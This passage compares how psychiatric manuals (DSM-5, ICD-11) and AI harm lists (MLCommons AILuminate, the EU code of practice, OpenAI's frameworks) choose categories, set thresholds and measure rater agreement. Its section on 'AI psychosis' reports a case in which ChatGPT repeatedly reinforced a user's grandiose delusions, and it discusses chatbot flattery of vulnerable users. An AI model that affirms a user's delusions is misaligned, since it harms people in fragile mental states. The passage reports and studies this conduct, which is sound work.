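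John Oldham, then the association's president, replied that 72% of the 153 task force and work group members had reported no relationship with the drug industry in the previous year. He objected that the study ignored how much members had reduced their ties to serve. Both sets of figures can be right, because the disclosures covered several years and Oldham counted only the previous year.

A 2024 study in the *BMJ* used Open Payments, a public database in which American companies must declare their payments to doctors, instead of relying on what members chose to report. Davis, Cosgrove and colleagues looked up the 92 US-based physicians among 168 contributors to the 2022 revision and found that 55 of them (60%) had received payments between 2016 and 2019, worth $14.2 million in total. Most of the money was for research, and the most common payments were for food and drink.

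These studies show that ties were common, but not that they changed a decision. To test that, researchers would have to compare how members with and without ties voted, but the association has not published individual votes. Limits on income also do not cover other interests. Escobar recalls that experts' and associations' attachment to particular criteria and labels created significant resistance to change.

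### Allen Frances's campaign

DSM-5's best-known critic was Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the work on DSM-IV. From 2009 he argued in articles, blogs and a book that the task force was too secretive and too ambitious. Members had signed confidentiality agreements, which Robert Spitzer, the editor of DSM-III, had attacked in 2008. Frances thought brain science was far from ready to support the "paradigm shift" that the task force had promised. He also warned that new or looser diagnoses would turn grief, childhood tantrums and the forgetfulness of old age into disorders, and that patients would take drugs they didn't need.

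Frances also criticised the association's interests. It earns money from the manual, and when the field trials ran late, it cancelled a planned second stage and kept to its publication date. Frances wanted a review by scientists the association had not chosen. More than 15,000 people signed a petition raising similar concerns, but the association refused an outside review.

The association's leaders replied in 2009 that the revision was more open than any before it. They added that Frances and Spitzer earned royalties from books tied to DSM-IV, which a new edition would make obsolete. Escobar's defence is also partly about their motives. He writes that the two men seemed to resent being excluded and that their reaction was "quite excessive".

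Whatever his motives, Frances was largely right about the science. Escobar himself says that the task force hoped to include biological markers and ended with "only modest changes". Frances's complaint about secrecy weakened once the association started posting drafts in 2010. He still had a good case for outside review, because the association appointed the scientific reviewers itself and kept their reports private.

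The dispute over grief was harder to settle. Under DSM-IV, doctors were not supposed to diagnose major depression in most people who had recently lost someone close. The task force removed this exception. Supporters of the removal argued that depression after a death resembles other depression, and that the exception could keep people from getting treatment. Critics replied that the change would medicalise normal sadness. The procedure did not require anyone to estimate how many more people would qualify for the diagnosis, which is a question on a 2017 checklist for changing disease definitions.

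The National Institute of Mental Health is the main American funder of psychiatric research. Shortly before DSM-5 came out, its director, Thomas Insel, announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories and towards its own framework. Escobar saw a conflict of interest in this too, because Insel was tying research money to a system he had helped to devise. Within weeks, Insel and the association's president-elect said in a joint statement that the two systems were complementary.

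### Proposals at any time

The association now makes some changes between editions, although it set out plans for the next one in 2026. Since late 2016, anyone has been able to propose a new disorder, a deletion or a change of criteria through its website. The proposer must supply evidence, for example that the change would make a diagnosis more valid or reliable, or reduce harm to patients. A steering committee screens proposals and sends promising ones to specialists. The public can then comment, and the association's board and assembly make the final decision.

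Prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis for intense grief that lasts more than a year in adults, entered the manual this way. DSM-5 had left an earlier version in Section III. Researchers submitted new evidence, the association invited comments in 2020, and the diagnosis appeared in the 2022 revision.

The WHO has many governments to satisfy when it revises the ICD. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* (Dalal and Sivakumar, 2009) notes that every country must report basic data on illness to the WHO using ICD categories. Anyone who registers on the WHO's online platform can propose a change to ICD-11 or comment on other users' proposals. WHO staff check that each proposal is complete. One committee advises on the medical science, and another, with members from national statistics and coding centres, advises on how the change would affect the data. The WHO then decides. It changes the main reporting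 categories only every five years but can change finer details every year.

Outside pressure can change a classification faster than this timetable suggests. ICD-11 originally included "old age" as a term for a general decline in health. Doctors and campaigners objected that the term treated age itself as a disease and might hide the real causes of older people's deaths. In early 2022 the WHO replaced it with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity".

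AI has few equivalents of these portals. Anyone can email a company about its harm list, but the company need not publish the suggestion or answer it.

### MLCommons and its hazard list

MLCommons set up its AI safety working group in late 2023. Maginative's *MLCommons Forms Working Group to Develop AI Safety Benchmarks* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the founding participants, along with universities such as Stanford and Chicago. Most of these companies make models that the group's benchmarks might grade.

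The group published a trial version, v0.5, in April 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal et al., 2024) reports that a small number of its authors did most of the work on the hazard list, with comments from weekly meetings. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 outside experts from civil society. They then refined the definitions by writing test prompts and seeing where the wording failed.

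To get onto the list, a hazard had to meet at least one of three criteria:

- countries widely recognise the activity as illegal
- it poses a particularly heightened risk to society, such as false information about elections
- it poses a particularly heightened risk to individuals, such as the exposure of private data

For illegality, the group pointed to the *Model Codes for Post-Conflict Criminal Justice*, template laws for countries rebuilding their legal systems after a war. This is a sensible way to find common ground, because a company in Texas and a regulator in Singapore can agree that murder and fraud belong on the list. It also lets the group answer anyone who accuses it of imposing its own morals.

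But illegality explains only part of the list. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons AILuminate*, a guide from an industry and research network, describes the hazards as usually illegal in most jurisdictions. That description fits violent crime and child sexual exploitation, but the list also covers pornography and health advice without a disclaimer, which are legal in many countries. These hazards had to meet one of the other two criteria, and "particularly heightened" is a matter of judgment. Vidgen and colleagues do not say which criterion each hazard met.

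The list had 13 hazards, and v0.5 tested seven of them. Version 1.0, named AILuminate, was released in December 2024 and tested all 12 hazards on its revised list.

| v0.5 (April 2024) | v1.0 (December 2024) |
|---|---|
| Tested: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate | Tested |
| Listed but not tested: privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content, specialised advice | Tested |
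| Listed but not tested: elections | Tested as part of specialised advice |

The definitions changed more than the headings. In v0.5, "sex-related crimes" included prostitution and indecent exposure. The v1.0 examples omit both and include bestiality. Prostitution is legal in several countries, including Germany and New Zealand, so it didn't fit well under a criterion that crimes be widely illegal. The v1.0 definition of non-violent crimes also includes hacking, which was not a v0.5 subcategory.

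*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group by then had eight teams with volunteer leaders and made design decisions, including which hazards to test, by consensus. The group's three chairs came from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology. Employees of Nvidia, Meta, Google, Intel and Qualcomm were among those who wrote or contributed to the paper, as was someone from the European Commission's AI Office.

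According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page, anyone can join the group, with no experience required, but Ghosh and colleagues say most participants were researchers and engineers. The page lists weekly meetings on Mondays at 9 a.m. California time, which is midnight or later in Beijing. Consensus among those who attend also leaves no record of who disagreed, whereas a vote at least shows how many did.

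MLCommons brought in outside specialists to work on prompts and scoring after it had chosen the categories. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* describes work by Tattle, an Indian organisation that wrote 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes with the help of social workers and journalists. Psychiatrists linked to Stanford developed a better way to judge answers about suicide.

The group used a stricter procedure to choose its suppliers of test prompts. Six members scored the bids on five criteria, and a seventh, who gave no scores, managed the process. Ghosh and colleagues report no comparable procedure for choosing hazards.

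#### Conflicts of interest and complaints

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* responds to the question of vendors' employees helping to write the test by saying that the organisation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, several outside suppliers write the prompts, and companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. Unlike the psychiatric association's rules, it sets no limit on what members may earn from an interested company. Such a limit would hardly work here, since many members work for those companies. The paper does at least list their affiliations, so readers don't need a payments database to find them.

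In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme is meant to turn benchmark results into a risk label that buyers can use to choose a supplier. Companies that help define the hazards would then compete for customers on the results, so their incentive to influence the definitions may grow.

A developer who disputes an official score can email MLCommons but can't see the prompts its model failed or use the model that judged the answers. This secrecy keeps developers from training their models to pass the test. It also makes appeals difficult, much as the private reviews did for DSM-5.

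The list of hazards has hardly changed since 2024. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether users can trick a model into breaking its rules, keeps the same 12 hazards and applies all but specialised advice. It uses a newer version of the assessment standard, which puts the instructions for rating an answer and the rules for what counts as a violation in separate documents. MLCommons can therefore change which answers fail without rewriting the hazards.

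### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. It chose 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on drafts and attend meetings, but they did not vote, and the chairs decided what to write.

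All the drafts gave companies some risks that they had to treat as systemic, and also mentioned further risks to consider.

| Version | Risks that companies had to assess |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; manipulation; large-scale discrimination; automated AI research |
| December 2024 | Large-scale discrimination still on the list |
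| March 2025 | Discrimination moves to the further list, leaving the first four risks |
| July 2025 (final) | The same four |

Automated AI research lost its separate entry during drafting. The final code treats a model that creates or improves other AI models as one possible source of "loss of control". This mainly changed the heading, but moving discrimination changed what companies had to do.

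Both sides of the argument over discrimination could cite the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition requires a risk to be specific to the most capable models, and supporters of the move said that discrimination is not, because a small, simple hiring model can discriminate too. They thought the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were a better way to deal with it. Industry groups also complained more generally that the drafts went beyond the Act and held developers responsible for what their customers do.

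Civil society groups pointed out that the same definition explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights. They argued that one widely used model could spread the same bias through thousands of products, which no small model could do. In March 2025, several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that making it voluntary to assess risks to rights and democracy was dangerous and undemocratic.

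The legal argument for the move is reasonable, but it does less to explain why manipulation stayed on the required list, since simple systems can manipulate people as well. The chairs may have expected manipulation, but not necessarily discrimination, to get worse as models improve.

The critics won a concession in the final version of the code. Companies that sign it must list other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess whether any is systemic for their model. A company can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk. When the Commission described its new enforcement powers in July 2026, "threats to fundamental rights" appeared alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That description makes rights sound more central than they are in the code.

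Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had only large online meetings. Developers had a special reason to be there, since they would have to follow the code, but they also had the most to gain from a short list.

#### What happens to those who disagree

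A company can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Refusing became riskier on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office can now fine developers and require them to withdraw a model.

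Members of the public have less influence over the list. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three new channels: one for public complaints, one for companies that build on another company's model, and one for whistleblowers. People can use them to report breaches of the rules, but not to propose a new systemic risk in the way a doctor can propose a new disease to the WHO.

The EU has a standing body that could raise such questions, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, though it can only advise. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the forum adopted rules of procedure in November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial members and one for the rest. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had criticised the downgrading of discrimination.

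### Lists decided inside one company

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has clearer rules for which risks to include than the MLCommons list does. The company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them, with no formal role for outsiders.

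A company can act quickly and use data that nobody else has, as OpenAI did with emotional reliance. It can also reverse a decision without needing anyone's agreement, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI gave even less explanation for its additions to the moderation list, such as the "illicit" categories.

The EU code now regulates part of this internal process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The company must describe this division in the safety framework the code requires. An outsider who can read the framework can find out who is responsible for a risk, but not why the company left another one out.

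### Did open procedures produce different categories?

The evidence mostly suggests that openness doesn't change which harms make the list, since open and closed procedures produce similar lists. Vidgen and colleagues compared the MLCommons list with 17 others and found similar categories. AILuminate does include privacy, defamation, intellectual property and specialised advice, which OpenAI's moderation service does not. But *AIR 2024* found that companies already had rules on some of these, such as privacy and medical advice.

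The EU code matches OpenAI's list of risks even more closely. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Nineteen months later, after four published versions and comments from hundreds of participants, the EU code required companies to assess almost the same four. This doesn't prove that the code's chairs copied OpenAI, because many researchers and governments had the same worries at the time.

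List makers also borrow from each other, which makes their lists more alike whatever procedure they follow. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, uses a taxonomy that draws on *AIR 2024*, the MLCommons list, international regulations and OpenAI's published safety reports. Meta based the categories of its guard model, Llama Guard 3, on the MLCommons hazards. A category that starts in one company's policy can therefore enter an open list that companies then use as a standard.

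A list's purpose seems to matter more than how openly it was drawn up. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) maps the EU's risks onto AILuminate's hazards. Nuclear and biological threats fit neatly under "indiscriminate weapons", but cyber offence is awkwardly matched with intellectual property and privacy violations, and loss of control has no counterpart. Both lists came from open procedures, but the EU's is for regulating the most capable models, while AILuminate's is for grading a chatbot's answers to single messages.

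Open processes did not make discrimination a required category either. The EU chairs moved it off the required list, and the MLCommons group left bias out of AILuminate. MLCommons says that testing for bias requires a longer context or repeated interactions. That can't be the whole reason, because Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot study that tests for it with pairs of single prompts that differ only in the person's gender. The harder problem is that AILuminate judges each answer separately, and a biased answer may look harmless until someone compares it with another one.

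Open procedures have produced better documentation. Anyone can see that MLCommons removed prostitution from its examples, or that the EU's list included discrimination in December but not in March. Critics of the EU draft could object while there was still time to change it, and they got a partial concession. Nobody outside OpenAI could object before the company dropped persuasion.

That case also suggests one real effect on the categories. The EU's chairs took discrimination off their required list but kept manipulation in the final code, three months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. OpenAI signed the code, so it still has to assess manipulation for the EU. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, the company set out how its practices fit the code.

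## Where one category ends and another begins

Once a harm is on a list, people still have to decide which cases count as that harm. Suppose somebody posts, "Chess players are vermin and someone should teach them a lesson." Two moderators could disagree about whether this is hate or harassment. They could agree on the category but disagree about whether the post is a threat or a joke, and so whether it is harmful at all. They could also disagree about whether to judge the post by its words, by the writer's intention, or by whether anyone later attacked a chess player.

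Disputes over which category a text belongs in need different solutions from disputes over what the writer meant. A rule about which groups count as targets of hate will settle an argument about categories, but it won't help anyone decide whether the writer was joking.

### Hate and harassment

In its moderation guide, OpenAI defines hate as content that expresses or encourages hatred of people for any of eight characteristics: race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. It defines harassment as harassing language towards any target. It classes hateful content about a group outside the list, such as chess players, as harassment.

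The post therefore changes category if the writer replaces "chess players" with "Hindus". The usual argument for such a rule is that hatred of a religious or ethnic group adds to discrimination its members already face, which is also why many countries have separate laws against it. But any list of groups leaves out some people who are attacked for who they are. OpenAI's list doesn't mention age or homelessness, so a call to beat up homeless people gets the same label as a call to beat up chess players.

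This line matters less than it seems to, because OpenAI's model flags each category separately and can flag one message under several. An app that blocks both hate and harassment will treat the two posts alike. The line does matter when an app blocks only hate or when someone is counting hateful messages.

### Instructions and information

A shoplifting guide falls under OpenAI's "illicit" category, but a shop's training leaflet on how thieves hide goods may contain the same facts. OpenAI's definition has no exception for such a leaflet and doesn't specify how detailed the advice must be to count. Its definition of sexual content does have an exception, for sex education and wellness.

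"Thieves often work in pairs" is information, and a step-by-step plan for two thieves is instruction, but a lot of real text falls between them. A broad definition of instruction is easier to apply and catches people who disguise a request as a question about prevention, but it also blocks security guards and crime writers. Whether blocking too much is worse than blocking too little depends on the crime. Wrongly blocking a question about shoplifting probably does more harm than answering it, and the reverse is true of nerve gas, yet a single "illicit" category covers both.

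### Content, intent, act or outcome

OpenAI's three self-harm categories overlap but have different focuses. The general category covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. "Self-harm/intent" covers statements by speakers that they are harming themselves or intend to. "Self-harm/instructions" mostly covers text that could help a reader self-harm, but it also includes encouragement that explains no method. Someone who writes that they plan to hurt themselves tonight needs a different response from someone who writes a guide, and an app that simply blocks both messages may leave the first person without help.

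Other lists classify by effect. Perspective API, a comment-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. Incident databases mostly record cases in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. A conversation can therefore count as self-harm in a company's log but never appear in an incident database.

Psychiatry has a similar problem. A mental disorder is supposed to harm the person who has it. Münch, Walter and Müller (2020) argue in *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* that two diagnoses, antisocial personality disorder and pedophilic disorder, rest on harm to other people instead. The 1994 DSM allowed a diagnosis of pedophilia only if it caused the person distress or impairment. Since the 2000 revision, having acted on the urges has been enough, so a clinician can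 base the diagnosis on an act that is a crime in most countries.

Münch and colleagues would limit pedophilic disorder to people whom it distresses or impairs and remove antisocial personality disorder, though they accept that such diagnoses give researchers a shared definition and help to pay for treatment and prevention. Their argument works because psychiatry now has a general definition of disorder that these diagnoses don't fit. Few AI harm lists define the kind of thing they classify, so it is harder to show that a category doesn't belong.

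### "AI psychosis"

Since 2025, journalists have used "AI psychosis" for cases in which people develop delusions, or have existing delusions worsen, during long conversations with chatbots. Clinicians disagree about whether this is a new condition, a new trigger for known conditions, or only a media label.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading news reports about "AI psychosis", but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). He and two co-authors propose sorting cases by the chatbot's role.

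| Role of the chatbot | What happens |
|---|---|
| Catalyst | A person with no history of psychosis develops symptoms |
| Amplifier | A patient's existing symptoms get worse |
| Co-author | The chatbot encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time |
| Object | The person's delusions are about the chatbot, for example that it has supernatural powers |

Torous counts only the catalyst role as AI psychosis in the strict sense, and thinks it is very rare. If someone who is already developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has special powers, taking the chatbot away will probably not stop the illness.

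The best evidence for a catalyst comes from individual patients. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Within eight weeks he was convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced this belief. He contacted several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

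Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The timing fits that conclusion, but mania often begins in a person's twenties anyway, and one case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Torous points out that people in such cases often stay up all night and withdraw from others, which can itself trigger psychosis in a vulnerable person. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a case where the cause is even harder to identify, because drugs can produce the same symptoms.

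In a larger study that appeared in October 2026, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there, because they had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). They found that such cases were rare. Of these cases, 61% involved patients in their first episode of psychosis (Dolan, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, 2026). Chatbots may help to start the illness, or people who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots. Medical records also miss any patient whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots.

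OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate is based on what people typed and doesn't measure the cause of any illness, so it doesn't contradict these findings.

Sceptics also doubt that the problem is new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. Torous replies that a chatbot, unlike a television, responds to the user and can agree with an unreasonable belief for weeks. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, combine the two views in a provisional explanation in which a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's flattery and false statements.

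Even the name "AI psychosis" is disputed. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told *Wired* in 2025 that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better term. *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post on a language mailing list, noted his term as a new coinage. But in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, an expert explains that any one of four kinds of symptom counts as psychotic. By that definition, patients who have only delusions still have psychosis.

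The evidence so far supports treating chatbots as a trigger for psychosis better than it supports a new disorder. Psychiatry already has a diagnosis defined by its cause, substance-induced psychosis, but that diagnosis requires that the drug be known to produce such symptoms. Nobody has shown this for chatbots in people who were not already vulnerable. A separate diagnosis would also need to give doctors information about treatment or recovery that existing diagnoses do not.

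### Grief and depression

The DSM's editors had to draw a line between depression and ordinary sadness. Under DSM-IV, a diagnosis of depression required at least five of nine symptoms for at least two weeks, with significant distress or impairment. *Perception of depressive symptoms by the Sardinian public* explains that the manual considered a patient's circumstances only in its exception for bereaved people, which did not apply after two months or to people with marked impairment or certain severe symptoms.

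Under this "bereavement exclusion", a woman whose husband had died three weeks earlier was usually considered to be grieving, while a woman with the same symptoms whose husband had just left her could be diagnosed with major depression. The DSM-5 task force removed this inconsistency by dropping the exclusion. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield and others had proposed extending it to divorce, job loss and similar events instead.

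Wakefield and the psychiatrist Michael First re-examined the studies behind the change that allowed doctors to diagnose depression after two weeks of grief, and found no good evidence for it. In a collection of views titled *DSM-5*, the London psychiatrist Carmine Pariante defends the change, which lets doctors diagnose bereaved people who are already clinically depressed.

The WHO made the opposite choice. Mario Maj, who chaired its working group on mood disorders, explains in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* that a depressive episode must not be "better accounted for by bereavement". A recent widow may therefore meet the criteria for depression under one manual but not the other.

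DSM-5 was also inconsistent about grief. According to *Prolonged grief*, the manual moved a proposed grief disorder to its appendix because of reluctance to treat grief as an illness, yet the same edition removed the bereavement exclusion from depression. The paper warns that grieving patients might then get antidepressants too early, although these drugs had not been particularly successful against prolonged grief.

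### Five symptoms, two weeks, twelve months

The five-symptom rule dates from DSM-III. In 2007, the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat asked the manual's editor, Robert Spitzer, why the committee had chosen five. Carlat recalls in *Dr. Robert Spitzer* that Spitzer said the number was arbitrary and came from asking clinicians and researchers how many symptoms they thought a patient should have before being diagnosed. When Carlat pressed him, Spitzer answered, "Because four just seemed like not enough. And six seemed like too much."

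A diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. There are 227 combinations that meet this rule, and two people can both qualify while sharing only one symptom.

*Boundaries of Major Depression* (1998) tested whether the five-symptom threshold for major depression marks a real boundary. Researchers interviewed about 2,000 female twins in Virginia up to three times over roughly five years. If the boundary were real, the risk of later depression and the risk of depression in the other twin should both have jumped between four symptoms and five. Both risks rose with the number of symptoms, but neither jumped at five. Women with only three or four symptoms had a higher risk than women without a depressive episode.

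The results didn't support the two-week rule either. Episodes of five to 13 days predicted future depression slightly more strongly than episodes of 14 to 29 days. All the twins were white women, so the result might not hold for everyone, but it is strong evidence against a natural boundary at five symptoms or two weeks.

Doctors have to decide whom to treat, so a threshold can be useful even if it doesn't mark a natural boundary. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) compares the DSM's thresholds with the cut-off for high blood pressure, which doctors choose to reduce heart disease. The essay argues that the DSM's thresholds don't clearly optimise anything, and that the editors of the next edition should explain the evidence for each one.

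#### A year of grief

By one account, politics partly determined how soon after a death prolonged grief disorder can be diagnosed. Holly Prigerson, whose research supported the diagnosis, told The New York Times (2022) that both main research teams could identify the disorder at six months. She said the American Psychiatric Association "begged and pleaded" for the threshold to be one year to avoid a public backlash, which she thought was politically smart.

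Psychiatry at the Margins' *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM* notes that a published history of the decision, written by people close to it, doesn't mention pleading. That published history attributes the DSM's longer limit partly to evidence that clinicians disliked the ICD's six-month rule. The two accounts are compatible, because clinicians and the public may have disliked the shorter limit for the same reason.

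The ICD still uses six months, and the two manuals also require different symptoms. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* calls the overlap between their definitions only moderate. Besides a year of grief, the DSM requires severe symptoms that exceed what the person's culture would expect. But Eisma (2023), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, argues that researchers have not yet shown that the disorder is distinct from normal grief. Prigerson estimated that about 4% of bereaved people would qualify. In a later survey of 1,137 bereaved people, 34% met the criteria on a questionnaire, which is not a clinical diagnosis.

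AI developers can choose thresholds more systematically by running a filter at several settings, counting the harmful messages it misses and the harmless ones it blocks, and picking the best balance for their users. But they count these errors against human labels, and people often disagree about the labels.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two raters label the same way. This can be misleading when a label is rare, because two people who hardly ever use it will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

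kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters read the same 100 messages and each labels 20 of them hateful. They agree that 12 messages are hateful and that 72 are not, so their observed agreement is 84%.

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each had picked 20 messages at random. Both would pick a given message 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would leave it out 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.50, which means the raters achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

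The result depends heavily on how common the label is, even if observed agreement stays at 84%.

| Messages each rater labels hateful | Both say hateful | Both say not hateful | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 42 | 50% | 0.68 |
| 20 | 12 | 72 | 68% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 82 | 82% | 0.11 |

In the last row, each rater flags ten messages, but they agree on only two, which a percentage alone would hide. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. That would mean a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if they had found half the answers acceptable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they had found 80% acceptable.

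### The DSM-5 field trials

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes the largest recent test of diagnostic agreement in psychiatry, carried out at 11 academic centres before DSM-5 came out. Researchers sampled patients so that less common disorders were well represented, then assigned each patient at random to two clinicians. The clinicians interviewed the patient on separate occasions in their usual way, without seeing earlier diagnoses, and filled in a computerised checklist.

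The trials produced reasonably precise estimates of agreement for 23 diagnoses. The researchers rated it as very good for five, good for nine, questionable for six and unacceptable for three.

| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa | Researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia | 0.78 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | Very good |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | Good |
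| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | Unacceptable |

About 30% of patients at the depression sites had the diagnosis. At a kappa of 0.28, if one clinician diagnosed depression, the chance that the second would agree was roughly 50%. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the chance was about 80%.

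Overlapping disorders explain part of the problem. If one clinician recorded depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress in a patient, and another thought post-traumatic stress accounted for everything, they would agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three. Agreement also varied by location. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto but 0.34 in Houston.

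#### How much agreement is enough

In January 2012, before the DSM-5 trial results were out, the statistician Helena Kraemer and other members of the DSM-5 team published a scale for judging them. They called a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 a realistic goal and one between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable. Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012) reports Kraemer's argument that earlier trials had probably inflated the figures and that many ordinary medical diagnoses are no more reliable.

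Critics thought this lowered the standard. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, replied that psychiatric researchers had traditionally treated kappas below 0.4 as poor, and that the DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 overall. They also checked one of the medical studies that Kraemer's team had cited for comparison, on children's skin infections, and found that it described kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as poor. A critic in *Psychiatric Times* wrote that accepting such figures would take psychiatry back more than 30 years.

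The DSM-5 team's best reply was to criticise the methods of earlier trials. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians had chosen which patients to assess, and the organisers had trusted them to work independently. Only three diagnoses or groups of diagnoses had 25 or more cases, and four perfect scores each came from three cases or fewer. Some earlier trials also had two clinicians rate the same interview, which, as Psychiatric News explains, leaves out how a patient's presentation may vary from day to day.

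The depression result supports the team on this point. The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so the lower score probably reflects a harder test more than a worse definition. But Spitzer and his colleagues were right that 0.28 is low for a diagnosis that leads to treatment. By the time the results appeared, the researchers had changed their label for this range from "acceptable" to "questionable", and Psychiatric News (2012) reported both words. The cutoffs between kappa labels are also arbitrary.

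Agreement did not determine what went into the manual either. The association left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder but included disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for children with severe temper outbursts, although that diagnosis had a kappa of 0.25 overall and close to zero at two of three sites.

### How far people agree about harm

Researchers who build datasets of harmful text measure agreement in a similar way, usually with versions of kappa for more than two raters. Björn Ross and colleagues (2016) asked people whether German tweets about refugees were hate speech. Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers look for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Seungju Han and colleagues (2024) built WildGuard, a guard model, and had three people label each item in its test set.

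| Study | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Is this tweet hate speech? | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Is this comment a personal attack? | 0.45 |
| Han and colleagues | Is this prompt harmful? | 0.55 |
| Han and colleagues | Is this response harmful? | 0.50 |
| Han and colleagues | Did the model refuse? | 0.72 |

The raters agreed most about whether the model had refused, which doesn't require a judgment about harm. The other figures resemble those for psychiatric diagnoses, but agreement was easier to reach on the AI datasets because their raters all read the same text. The DSM-5 clinicians interviewed patients separately, and patients might describe their symptoms differently each time.

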